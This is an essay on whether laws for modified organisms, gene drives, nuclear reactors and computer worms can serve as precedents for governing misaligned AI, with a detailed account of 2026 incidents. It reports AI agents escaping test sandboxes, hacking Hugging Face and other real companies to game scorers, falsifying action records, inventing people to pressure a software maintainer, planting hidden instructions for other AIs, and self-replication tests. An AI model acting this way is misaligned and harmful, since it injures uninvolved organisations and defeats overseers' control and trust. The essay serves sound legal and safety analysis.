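# Laws on technologies that spread by themselves as precedents for governing misaligned AI

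## What do these laws have in common, and what is being compared with them?

Some technologies can spread, or cause damage far from where something went wrong, without anyone intending harm. A genetically modified fish that escapes from a farm may breed in the wild. A computer program that copies itself can spread through a network overnight. The fire at the Chernobyl reactor in 1986 sent radioactive material over much of Europe. Governments have written laws for such hazards, since the 1950s for nuclear hazards. Four sets of these laws are possible precedents for governing artificial intelligence (AI) systems that act, or copy themselves, against their builders' wishes. The laws cover living modified organisms, gene drives, nuclear reactors and self-spreading computer programs.

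Wilson's *Minimizing Global Catastrophic and Existential Risks from Emerging Technologies through International Law* grouped AI with bioengineering and nanotechnology when the dangers of AI still seemed decades away. Wilson concluded that no international convention dealt adequately with the risks of bioengineering, and proposed one new treaty for all three fields. How to govern misaligned AI became a practical question in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that one of its systems had broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a hub for AI developers (ABC News, *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability*, 2026).

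### Misaligned AI and misused AI

Researchers call an AI system misaligned when it pursues aims that its developers and users did not intend, and they distinguish this from misuse, in which a person uses the system to do harm. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a safety plan from Google DeepMind, separates the two by which actor, if any, has bad intent. A hacker who has an AI system attack critical infrastructure is misusing it, while a system that gives its overseers a persuasive answer it "knows" to be wrong is misaligned. The plan uses "know" very broadly, to include even biases that training has left in the system. If a system does damage without knowing it, for example by overloading a power line that needed maintenance, the plan classes this separately as a mistake.

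Misalignment can arise without carelessness or malice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes two ways this can happen. Developers may reward a stand-in for their actual goal. In one experiment, human feedback made AI systems better at convincing evaluators that their answers were correct, but no better at answering correctly. Or the system may learn the wrong lesson from its training. Researchers taught an AI agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

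Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, uses contrasting stories to show what this means for criminal law. In one, a user has an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks with little supervision) plan a bank robbery. Ordinary law applies because the user acted and meant to commit the crime. In the other, a user tells an agent to "make me lots of money" and later finds that it has set up an illegal pyramid scheme with staff it hired online. Neither the user nor the developer intended a crime. The agent is not a legal person and cannot legally have a guilty mind, and the hired staff are liable only if they knew what they were part of. Krook calls this a responsibility gap, a term Andreas Matthias coined in 2004 for harm by machines whose makers could not foresee their behaviour.

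The act itself is clear enough, but prosecutors lack a person with the required state of mind. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing that replacing "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the reports on OpenAI's incidents would produce something like a criminal indictment, according to CyberScoop's *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (2026). An analysis at Just Security, a law and policy site, argues that there may be no clearly blameworthy individual even when investigators know all the facts. Charging the developer as the main offender typically requires proof of knowledge or wilfulness. Charging it with assisting someone else's crime requires specific intent, which is hard to prove for a product with so many lawful uses.

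Enforcement policy can widen the gap. FBI director Kash Patel told Congress in September 2026 that the bureau should go after people who create models "with the intention to commit a criminal act", ABC News reported. A policy limited to such people leaves out misaligned systems. Someone may still be charged despite a gap in the law. After an Uber self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, prosecutors found no basis for holding the company criminally liable and charged the human safety driver. *Operational Agency* (2026) uses the case to argue that the nearest human may be blamed, however little control that person had.

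Misuse and misalignment can overlap. Shah and colleagues give the example of a misaligned system that might recruit a malicious person to help it smuggle out a copy of itself. A bad outcome also doesn't prove misalignment. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) points out that an aligned system may cause harm by accident and a misaligned one may cause none, so anyone who infers misalignment from harm is reasoning from hindsight. If a legislature made misalignment the test for liability, it would therefore be hard to prove in court. It would be easier to attach duties to something observable, such as the release of a system, the appearance of a copy on a stranger's computer, or a financial loss.

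### Ways of making someone answer for harm

Legal systems can hold a person responsible on several grounds, which differ mainly in what the accuser must prove about that person's state of mind. In the ABC News report, Jack Nelson, a security and legal executive at the software company Ivanti, compared AI developers to a tiger owner who puts no lock on the cage. The owner did not want the tiger to hurt anyone but knew that it could. Variations on this example can illustrate each of the grounds.

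If a tiger's owner opens the cage so that the animal will maul a neighbour, the owner intends the harm, and a criminal court will treat the tiger much as it would treat a knife. In the comparison of legal systems in *The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around* (2019), intent can also cover a person who does not want the harm but foresees it as virtually certain. An owner who let the tiger loose in a crowded market to film the panic would fit that description.

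Recklessness means knowingly taking an unjustified risk, as an owner does by going away for the weekend knowing that the lock is broken. It lies between intent and carelessness, and belongs to the common-law tradition of countries such as England and the United States. According to *The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around*, civil-law systems, which include most of continental Europe, have no exact equivalent, and the closest is "conscious negligence". An international rule on reckless AI development would therefore mean slightly different things in different courts.

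Suppose instead that the owner never thought about the lock, though a careful keeper would have tested it. That is negligence, and the owner usually has to pay compensation if the neighbour can show that the owner took less than reasonable care. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025) explains that most US courts reduce or refuse the payment if the neighbour was partly at fault, for example by reaching through the bars. Negligence is a workable test when people agree on what makes a cage secure. Developers of AI agents are still finding out how their test environments fail, so courts have less of an agreed standard to judge them by.

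Under strict liability, the owner of an escaped animal must pay for the harm it does even if the owner had checked the lock and a falling tree broke it. The Animals Act 1971 imposes this liability on keepers of dangerous species in England and Wales. US courts apply strict liability to abnormally dangerous activities and in many cases about defective products. *The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around* notes that foreseeability remains central to strict liability, which limits its reach. People can foresee that a tiger might maul someone, but an AI developer could argue that nobody expected what its system did. That argument weakens as more incidents become public. England otherwise tends to avoid strict liability, but its courts often interpret the duty of care so broadly that the defendant loses anyway. Krook would use strict liability offences against developers for harm to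 the public, and reserve intent-based offences for people who knowingly bypass an AI system's safeguards.

Prior permission, by contrast, applies before the tiger arrives. In Great Britain, the Dangerous Wild Animals Act 1976 requires the owner to have a licence and insurance against damage. The local council must consider a vet's report on the premises before it grants the licence. Keeping a tiger without a licence is an offence even if the animal never leaves its cage, and no one has to establish the intentions of the tiger or its owner. The drawback is that careful owners must also wait and pay for a licence.

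The case for requiring permission in advance is stronger for things that are better at multiplying. Keepers can usually recapture an escaped tiger, but they cannot recapture an organism that has spread through a wild population by breeding, and compensation does not restore that population to what it was.

### The four families of law

Governments adopted the Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety in 2000. It covers living modified organisms (LMOs), which are organisms with a new combination of genetic material obtained through modern biotechnology. Its central rule is advance informed agreement, under which the importing country must consent before the first shipment of an LMO meant for release into the environment.

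A gene drive is a genetic element that passes to more than the usual half of an organism's offspring, so it can spread through a wild population, such as malaria-carrying mosquitoes. No treaty deals only with gene drives. Governments debate them mostly under the Cartagena Protocol and its parent treaty, the Convention on Biological Diversity. Sayapin (2026) observes in *International Law for a Fragile World* that a release that one state authorises may change ecosystems across an entire region for generations.

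Much of nuclear safety law followed the Chernobyl accident. Conventions require states to report accidents that could affect other countries, to cooperate in emergencies and to regulate their power reactors. A separate group of treaties, the oldest from 1960, makes a reactor's operator alone liable for damage, even if no one proves it was at fault. Lawyers call putting all liability on one party "channelling".

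A worm is a program that copies itself from computer to computer over a network. The law on worms is mainly criminal law, such as the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986. Sokhansanj (2026) notes in *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?* that hacking laws like this assume a human intended the break-in, and that AI agents now call this assumption into question.

The hazards are quite different from one another. Organisms reproduce and can evolve as they do. Computer worms copy themselves, though only onto machines that people can in principle patch or unplug. Even so, according to Sayapin, the 2017 NotPetya malware, initially directed at Ukraine, did billions of dollars of damage to multinational companies. A nuclear reactor stays where it was built, but an accident can send radioactive material across borders. That material can contaminate land for decades but does not multiply. An AI system capable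 of autonomous replication could copy itself to other computers and keep the copies running without human help. It would most closely resemble a worm, but unlike an ordinary worm, it could also work out new ways to break into computers as it spread.

Unlike a reactor, a misaligned AI system may try to get around its own safeguards, which also weakens the nuclear comparison in particular. Shah and colleagues expect standard safety engineering, such as testing, to deal with most severe harm from AI mistakes, but they plan for a misaligned system as they would for an untrusted insider at a company. A reactor accident looks more like an AI mistake than like misalignment, so rules that rely on engineers finding and fixing faults may only partly apply to misaligned AI.

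### Nuclear safety and the spread of nuclear weapons

Writers on AI often refer to a different body of nuclear law. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) treats the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) together as one of the clearest historical analogues for governing advanced AI. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) lists the NPT under "nuclear safety", next to the conventions on reactor safety, accident notification and assistance.

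Nuclear non-proliferation and nuclear safety treaties have different purposes. Under the NPT, in force since 1970, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, and IAEA inspectors check that they do not divert nuclear material from peaceful uses to bombs. The inspectors have to allow for governments that lie. Nuclear safety law is designed for operators who want to avoid an accident as much as their neighbours do, and it works largely through standards and reports that other states can criticise. The IAEA has a role in both areas, which probably explains some of the confusion between them.

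The NPT is therefore the closer model for keeping dangerous AI away from people who would turn it into a weapon, and safety law is the closer model where nobody intends harm. Misaligned AI blurs this division a little because the system itself may conceal what it is doing. Weapons inspectors have long experience with concealment by governments, but an AI inspector might face a deceptive system whose developer is honest.

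### How treaties bind

A treaty binds only the states that are parties to it. A state usually becomes a party by ratifying the treaty, which often requires a vote in the national legislature. Signing is normally not enough. The United States signed the Convention on Biological Diversity in 1993 but never ratified it, so it is not a party. Treaties of this sort also place their duties on states, so they bind a biotechnology firm or an AI developer only through the national laws that implement them.

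The parties to an environmental treaty typically meet every year or two and adopt decisions. Most of these decisions are not binding in the way the treaty's text is, because states ratified the text and not whatever their delegates might agree later. Changing the text requires an amendment, which usually applies only to states that accept it. Some treaties give the meeting more power. Under the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on the ozone layer, the parties can speed up the phase-out of chemicals already on its lists by a vote that binds all of them. Without such a power, a decision serves as guidance, and courts may use it when they interpret the text. Much of what governments have agreed internationally about gene drives is in decisions of this weaker kind.

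### What counts as a precedent

For a legislator facing a new technology, a precedent is a body of law whose record helps predict how a similar rule would work. This is a looser sense than a judge's, which is an earlier ruling on a similar case. To be useful to the legislator, the older law should deal with a similar hazard and contain a rule that worked. The conditions that made the rule work should also exist for the new technology, or governments should be able to create them.

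How closely AI must resemble the hazard a law was written for depends on the rule being borrowed. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews proposals for a new AI institution that would combine separate functions from the IAEA, the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN's climate science panel and the particle physics laboratory CERN. Such an institution could copy how CERN shares a costly research programme even if AI does not resemble a particle accelerator. By contrast, a rule on how far apart to plant modified and ordinary crops depends entirely on how pollen travels. Sayapin raises the more general doubt that international law regulates the conduct of identifiable actors, while technological harm increasingly comes from systems that no single actor controls. Sayapin would have states assess and manage such risks continuously, before anything goes wrong.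 This objection is strongest against precedents that require identifying who is responsible for harm, and much weaker against licensing.

The success of these laws is hard to measure. Twenty years without a disaster may mean that a law worked, that engineers had other reasons to be careful, or that the hazard was smaller than people feared. Better evidence comes from what officials and courts did under the law, such as refusing permits, learning of accidents in time to respond, and awarding compensation to victims. A documented failure is also useful if the reason for it is known.

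These laws rely on conditions that are easy to overlook. Customs officers can hold a sack of modified seed at a port because seed is bulky and travels with papers. A reactor has a fixed address and an operator named on its licence. An AI model is a file, and a copy on someone else's server may have no known operator. A government that borrowed either rule would have to find another point where officials could step in.

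## Have AI systems already acted or spread beyond their makers' control?

AI systems have acted beyond their makers' control. During tests in 2026, systems built by OpenAI and Anthropic broke into the computers of organisations unconnected to the tests, although nobody had asked them to. According to the companies, the systems reached those computers over the internet, and neither company describes a system setting up a copy of itself elsewhere. However, some AI systems have copied themselves in laboratory tests under easy conditions.

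A developer can switch off a misbehaving system that runs on the developer's servers, but may be unable to switch off a copy running on a stranger's computer.

### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure how well AI agents find and use security flaws in software. It had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, and had put the agents in a sandbox meant to be cut off from the internet. Most of the agents that caused trouble ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and did not plan to release. Others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of which was already on sale. OpenAI acknowledged in its August 2026 technical report that no model had ever solved 198 of the tasks. Agents stuck on these tasks were the most likely to look for a way around the test.

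In May, agents in training had already begun leaving one another notes in a shared software store, and some of the agents had reached the internet. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on June 27, but on-call staff decided that the test did not need to stop. The agents' activity crashed the store on July 4. OpenAI found that the agents had gained administrator access to the store. It closed the security holes it knew of and resumed testing on July 7.

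Agents were back on the internet a day later. The first public accounts, including Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien's policy memo *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, put the escape at around July 9. OpenAI's later report dates the first access to July 8 and describes a further breakout, through a previously unknown software flaw, on the night of July 9. The agents then found login credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed online. On July 11 they ran their own commands on Hugging Face's servers for the first time, and in under 13 hours had administrator-level access to several groups of machines.

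By July 13 they had run code on 41 of the company's servers, downloaded four private code repositories, and taken credentials and a limited amount of internal data. They had also used four accounts on four other services, according to an update to OpenAI's first statement (2026). Hugging Face recorded more than 17,000 events, and The Decoder puts the total at about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence that the intruder had altered the company's public models and datasets.

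Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' records. They counted roughly 1,200 agents that had found a way to communicate, though OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). These agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 agents joined the attack.

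OpenAI described the agents as looking for the test's solutions, while Wijk and colleagues concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scoring program worked so that they could fool it. Either way, the agents attacked a company to cheat on a test. Their written reasoning showed that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside the task, so it is hard to class the episode as a mistake, in the sense of a system doing damage unknowingly.

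Hugging Face detected the intrusion with its own AI-assisted monitoring. It published a notice on July 16 and reported the break-in to law enforcement, but could not tell whose AI was responsible. The next day OpenAI, a worried customer, contacted Hugging Face to ask whether its data was safe. On July 19 an alert led OpenAI to agents misbehaving inside its own network. Investigators found Hugging Face credentials among the files those agents had used, and on July 20 the two companies worked out that they were probably looking at the same incident. OpenAI disclosed it on July 21. OpenAI took twelve days from the first internet access to connect its models with the attack, and it made the connection partly because Hugging Face had gone public.

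### Other incidents came to light

OpenAI's admission led Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on July 30, reports that Anthropic's Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations. Each model had been assigned to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but they actually had it because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular.

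In the most damaging case, a fictional company in the exercise shared its name with a real one. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company in four separate runs and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. In all four runs it eventually recognised that the company was real but carried on. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public code library, where it stayed for about an hour. Fifteen systems ran it. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from that system to go further into the company's systems. A third model, built for internal research, scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application before it concluded that the target was real and stopped.

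A wider search later found a fourth break-in, from January 2026. Covino and colleagues had called the Hugging Face incident the first publicly disclosed and verified case of AI models compromising an uninvolved party's systems on their own from start to finish. Anthropic's models had done something similar months earlier, but the public did not yet know about it. Covino and colleagues distinguish such cases from a Chinese state-sponsored spying campaign in 2025, in which human hackers directed Claude.

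In late July, agents in a cybersecurity exercise run by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. The actions occurred in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. The worst, described in AISI's *Incident Report*, was an attempt to slip malicious code into a public software project. The agent invented several people to press the project's maintainer into accepting the code, but the maintainer refused. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so they had not escaped, and a reporting rule that covered only escapes would miss a case like this.

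The actions Anthropic disclosed in October were less serious. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude submitting a sensitive form on a real website, getting around restrictions on data, and using a basic software flaw to run commands on a server. Some of the websites involved belonged to US federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world effects minimal.

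On July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a made-up tip about an unsolved murder while working on an assignment to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected webpages, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that the police criticised Anthropic for taking two months to report the incident. Anthropic has since cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, according to Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026).

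| Incident | When it happened (2026) | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face break-in | July 8–13 | Hugging Face by July 16; OpenAI made the connection on July 20 |
| Anthropic's first three cases | From April | Anthropic, searching old records, on July 24 |
| Anthropic's fourth case | January | Anthropic, after a further search in August |
| AISI's tests | July 25–28 | AISI's security monitoring on July 28 |
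| False tip to police | July 18 | Anthropic, which informed the police about two months later |

AISI stopped its runs within an hour of the alert, but by then the activity had lasted up to three days. The two victims that Anthropic managed to reach in July had noticed nothing. Without the search of old records, those break-ins might never have been discovered. A duty to report incidents would therefore achieve little unless developers also had to look for them.

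### Human error or misaligned AI?

Some accounts attribute these incidents to human error. Anthropic argued in July that its cases were closer to an operational failure than to misalignment, since its models had not forced their way out and had reason to think that everything they met was part of the exercise. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* also attributes the incidents to a misconfiguration rather than "a model deciding to break out". Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* adds that a review of recent internal tests found no model breaking through its own sandbox to reach outside systems, though models had taken advantage of several faulty settings.

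People made mistakes. Anthropic and Irregular did not check that the test machines were offline. OpenAI gave its agents tasks that were probably impossible, and its staff let the test continue after the June alert. AISI conceded that its test design had partly enabled what happened and that it had been slow to reconsider open internet access as models improved.

By September, however, Anthropic had largely withdrawn its first explanation. It now found two kinds of misalignment in its models: biased reasoning, which favoured whatever conclusion let the task continue, and recklessness. (Anthropic uses "recklessness" for the behaviour of a model. A criminal court would ask about the state of mind of a person.)

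Some of the evidence came from reruns, in which researchers restarted Mythos 5 at points in the middle of the incident and changed what it saw. Stronger hints that the internet was real had little effect on its actions, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of the model, shown the same computer outputs without the history of the task, were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. The research model that had stopped by itself kept attacking in most reruns, which makes its earlier stop less reassuring. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models.

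These results are strong evidence that human error is not the whole explanation. If the models had only believed a false instruction, better evidence should have corrected that belief. Human error explains the OpenAI case even less well, because those agents exploited an unknown flaw to get out and recognised that they were out of bounds.

"Rogue AI" overstates these cases if it means a system with plans of its own. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned exercise in its four cases, and no attempts to evade oversight. OpenAI's agents did tamper with records of their actions. Wijk and colleagues found small falsifications in about 7% of the records they evaluated, but wherever the agents explained why, they were trying to fool the automatic scorer, not people. In *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) calls such conduct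 "genie behavior", which is a better name because a genie in a story grants a wish in a way the wisher never wanted.

The two explanations are compatible. If someone leaves a laboratory door open, the error is human, but the damage also depends on what the laboratory keeps inside. Laws on dangerous organisms and reactors regulate both the operators' conduct and the hazard itself, and the incidents of 2026 are a reason to do the same for AI.

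### Can AI systems copy themselves?

To replicate without help, an AI system must obtain computing power, and perhaps money to pay for it. It also needs a copy of its own weights, the very large files of numbers that make up a trained model. It then has to install them on a new machine and keep the copy running when someone tries to remove it.

In the Hugging Face attack, the number of agents grew because OpenAI launched more on July 10 and 11, and activity fell as their runs ended. The agents had put their own code on other people's servers, but the models directing it still ran at OpenAI. The company stopped the ExploitGym tests on July 20 and had shut down all work with that family of research models by July 23, except for one version that it found and stopped on July 29. Anthropic stated that Claude had not copied itself out in the three cases it disclosed in July.

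Pan, Dai and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai had already tested whether models could replicate when told to. In *Frontier AI Systems Have Surpassed the Self-Replicating Red Line* (2024), they gave two freely downloadable models the tools to run commands on a computer. A trial succeeded if a separate copy ended up running. Meta's Llama model succeeded in five of ten trials and Alibaba's Qwen model in nine of ten. In a 2025 follow-up, the group found that 11 of 32 systems could replicate, some of them small enough to run on a personal computer.

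The conditions were easy because the models already had access to their own weights and nobody was defending the computer. Copying files and starting a program is routine work for an AI agent, so the trials provide little evidence about whether a system could steal guarded weights or keep running on a machine whose owner wanted to remove it.

AISI's *RepliBench* (Black, Stickland and colleagues, 2025) covers more of the process. It divides replication into four parts: obtaining resources, getting the weights out, installing them on new computers and persisting there. It tested five models on 86 tasks in 20 groups. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts in 15 of the 20 groups. On the hardest versions of the tasks, it did so in 9 of the 20. Models could rent cloud computers and copy weights past simple security, but they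 struggled with the identity checks that some services require and with setting up copies that would last. The study concluded that none of the five posed a credible threat of replicating itself. Later in 2025, AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* put success on its replication tests at about 60%, up from about 5% two years before.

Those figures describe models that are now well out of date, but the 2026 incidents offer some clues about how newer ones would do. Mythos 5 tried and failed to get money for a phone number in several ways, then found a free email service that did not ask for one. OpenAI's agents gained control of well-defended machines, which is harder than renting them. Neither incident tested whether a model could steal its own weights and keep a copy running. Theft is unnecessary for models whose weights anyone can download. Hugging Face used such a model, GLM-5.2, on its own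 servers to analyse the attack.

During the incidents, some AI systems used what earlier ones had left behind. On July 19, a different OpenAI model found keys and code left by earlier agents and used them to regain administrator access. In AISI's tests, one agent left public instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents followed them. Switching off the first system does not remove the keys, code, accounts or instructions it left, so a developer's duties after an incident would have to include removing them.

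### AI-driven worms

A worm can use AI without containing an AI model. *Here Comes the AI Worm* (Cohen, Bitton and Nassi, 2024) showed in a laboratory that a piece of text containing instructions could spread among AI email assistants without copying the models. Each assistant that processed the text repeated it in messages to others. In a related case, one of the agents in AISI's tests planted hidden instructions on the open internet where it expected other AI systems to find and carry them out. AISI did not report that these instructions spread further.

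A more capable worm might use a model to work out how to enter each new computer. If a company hosted the model, it could cut off the worm's access once it recognised the traffic, and a regulator would know which company to contact. If the worm instead ran a downloadable model on the computers it had taken over, there would be no such provider, and defenders would have to clean and repair the infected machines one by one, as they do with ordinary worms.

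## How does the Cartagena Protocol decide whether a modified organism may cross a border?

The Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety relies on prior permission from the importing country. The exporter describes the organism, the importing country's government assesses the risk, and the shipment cannot proceed until that government agrees.

### Origin and membership

The Convention on Biological Diversity of 1992 required its parties to consider a separate agreement on modified organisms. They decided to negotiate one in 1995, according to the Convention's *Adoption of the Cartagena Protocol and interim arrangements*. Negotiators hoped to finish the text in Cartagena, Colombia, in February 1999, but the talks broke down, largely over trade in grain. Governments adopted the Protocol in Montreal on 29 January 2000 but kept Cartagena in the name. It had 103 signatures by the deadline in June 2001,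 according to the Biosafety Clearing-House's *Parties to the Cartagena Protocol and its Supplementary Protocol*. It entered into force on 11 September 2003, ninety days after the fiftieth ratification.

The Convention on Biological Diversity's *Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety Ratification List* (2026) lists 173 parties, including the European Union, Brazil, China and India. The United States, Canada, Argentina and Australia are not parties, although all four grow modified crops commercially. They negotiated alongside Chile and Uruguay as the "Miami Group" of grain exporters, and of the six only Uruguay has since joined. The United States never ratified the Convention on Biological Diversity and would have to join it first, because the Protocol is open only to the convention's parties.

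### What counts as a living modified organism

The *Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety to the Convention on Biological Diversity* (2000), as reproduced by the Centre for International Law, defines a living organism as any biological entity "capable of transferring or replicating genetic material", including sterile organisms and viruses, though many biologists would not call viruses alive. A living modified organism (LMO) is one that has a new combination of genes obtained through modern biotechnology. Modern biotechnology means laboratory techniques that work directly on DNA or RNA, or the fusion of cells from different taxonomic families, provided that the techniques overcome natural barriers and are not used in traditional breeding.

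A modified maize kernel is a living modified organism (LMO), but the flour milled from it is not, because flour cannot reproduce or pass on its genes. The definition does not depend on the maker's purpose, so a crop designed to feed the hungry and one designed to poison them would both qualify. A mosquito carrying a gene drive also qualifies.

The second stage is easier to criticise because it tests how an organism was made. An aggressive new grass produced by ordinary crossing falls outside the treaty, however far it spreads. Canada's domestic law avoids this by regulating plants with new traits, whatever method produced them. But an official can apply a test based on method by checking laboratory records, before anyone knows how the organism behaves in the field. Legislators defining risky AI systems would face a similar choice between a definition based on how developers made a system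 and one based on what it can do.

The definition of a living modified organism (LMO) covers many harmless organisms, so other articles narrow the treaty's reach. The treaty applies only to LMOs that may harm biological diversity, taking human health into account. The parties can also exempt particular LMOs from the consent procedure if they agree that those LMOs are unlikely to do harm.

### A modified seed's first shipment

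Suppose a company in Brazil has given cotton a gene for a toxin that kills caterpillars and wants to sell the seed to farmers in Kenya. Both countries are parties to the protocol, and the farmers will sow the seed in open fields, so the advance informed agreement procedure applies to the first shipment.

Brazil must notify Kenya's biosafety authority in writing, or make the company do so. The notification must identify the exporter, the importer and the cotton, and explain where the new gene came from and how the company inserted it. It must also describe the habitats where the cotton could persist or multiply, give the quantity of seed, and include an existing risk assessment. If Brazil has banned the cotton, the notification must disclose the ban and the reasons for it. Brazilian law must require the company's information to be accurate. The company can ask Kenya to keep trade secrets confidential,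 but not its own name, a general description of the cotton, a summary of the risk assessment or the plans for an emergency.

Kenya has 90 days to acknowledge the notification. In its reply, it says whether the notification looks complete and whether it will decide under its own law, which must be consistent with the Protocol, or under the Protocol's procedure. If it uses the Protocol's procedure, it also tells the company within those 90 days whether to wait for written consent or whether it may ship after at least 90 days without a further answer. The company may treat Kenya's silence as permission to ship the seed only if Kenya has already chosen the second option.

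Kenya must then make sure that someone assesses the risk. Annex III of the Protocol sets out the steps, which for the cotton might go as follows:

1. The assessor identifies new characteristics that could do harm, in this case the toxin in the leaves.
2. The assessor estimates how likely the harm is. Wild cotton may grow close enough to receive the gene through pollen, and harmless insects may feed on the crop.
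3. The assessor considers how bad the results would be, for example if wild cotton became resistant to caterpillars and crowded out other plants.
4. The assessor combines likelihood and consequences into an estimate of the overall risk.
5. The assessor recommends whether Kenya can accept the risk or manage it, perhaps by keeping the crop a certain distance from wild cotton.

If doubt remains, Kenya can request more information, impose safeguards or monitor the crop after release. The assessor must compare the modified cotton's risks with those of ordinary cotton, and treat each organism and environment as a separate case. Kenya must also try to ensure that the cotton has been observed for a period suited to its life cycle. The parties are still working on how to do such assessments, and adopted another decision on the subject in October 2026, according to the Convention on Biological Diversity's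 *UN Biodiversity Conference charts Yerevan Pathway to accelerate global action for nature* (2026).

Kenya can make the company carry out the assessment and pay for it. This spares a poor country the expense, but the company, which has the most to gain from approval, may then produce the main evidence. AI developers are in a similar position when they test their own models. To protect itself, Kenya may ask for more evidence and does not have to accept what the company submits.

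Within 270 days of receiving the notification, Kenya must approve the import, prohibit it, ask for more information or extend the deadline. Days spent waiting for the company's information do not count towards the 270. Kenya must give reasons unless it approves without conditions. It may also consider some social and economic effects, such as those on indigenous communities that depend on local varieties.

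If Kenya sends nothing within the 270 days, its silence does not count as consent. This favours countries with few trained officials, since an exporter gains nothing by overwhelming them with paperwork. The exporter, however, may wait a long time, because the Protocol puts no upper limit on an extension.

When Kenya approves a first shipment, it also explains how it will treat later ones, so the company does not have to apply again for each one. Kenya can change its decision at any time in light of new scientific information, and must tell the company why within 30 days. The company can ask for a review if circumstances change, and Kenya must answer within 90 days. If Kenya withdraws an approval, it can stop further imports, but it may be unable to remove a gene that has already passed into wild cotton.

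### Exemptions and lighter procedures

The cotton went through the full procedure because of its intended use. Living modified organisms intended for other uses enter under lighter rules, although the importing country may still regulate them under its own law.

| What crosses the border | What the Protocol requires |
|---|---|
| Seeds, fish or other LMOs for release into the environment | Consent before the first shipment |
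| LMOs for contained use, such as mice for a laboratory | No advance consent if the use meets the importing country's standards |
| LMOs passing through on the way to another country | No advance consent from the country of transit, which may regulate the transport |
| Medicines for humans that other international agreements or organisations deal with | The Protocol does not apply to the shipment |
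| Crops for food, animal feed or processing | Notice of approvals through a shared database; the importing country decides under its own law |

Contained use is the exemption closest to the AI incidents of 2026. To qualify, a laboratory or other facility must have specific measures that "effectively limit" the organism's contact with and impact on the outside world. OpenAI and Anthropic had meant their tests to be cut off from the internet, so a rule that took the developer's word for containment would have exempted them. Under the Protocol, an exporter's sincere belief is not enough, because the importing country sets the standard for containment.

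The lighter procedure for food crops matters most commercially because shipments of grain and soybeans are far larger than those of seed. A country that approves such a crop for domestic use must inform the others within 15 days if the crop may be exported, but it does not have to ask each of them for consent. A developing country that has no law of its own on such imports can declare that it will decide within 270 days, after a risk assessment. If it then misses the deadline, this counts as neither consent nor refusal, a weaker default than the one for seeds.

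A maize kernel sold as food will often grow if a farmer plants it, so the Protocol requires documents with the cargo to state that it "may contain" LMOs and that they are not intended for release into the environment. The exporter's intended use therefore determines the procedure, although the biological risk depends partly on what people do with the grain after it arrives.

### Deciding without scientific certainty

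The Protocol applies precaution to imports by letting a government restrict them to avoid or reduce possible harm, even when scientists do not know how great the harm might be. This rule appears in Article 10 for organisms meant for release into the environment and in Article 11 for food crops.

Both articles refer to "potential adverse effects". Principle 15 of the 1992 Rio Declaration, the best-known statement of precaution, sets a higher threshold of "serious or irreversible damage" and calls for cost-effective measures. The Protocol endorses Principle 15 in its opening articles, but its import rules omit both the higher threshold and the cost-effectiveness condition.

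The rule allows Kenya to refuse the cotton because the evidence is thin, but Kenya may also approve it on the same evidence. Either decision needs a risk assessment under the Protocol. Under Annex III, assessors should not treat a lack of knowledge as proof of any particular level of risk, or of no risk. Ignorance alone is therefore not a reason to refuse or to approve.

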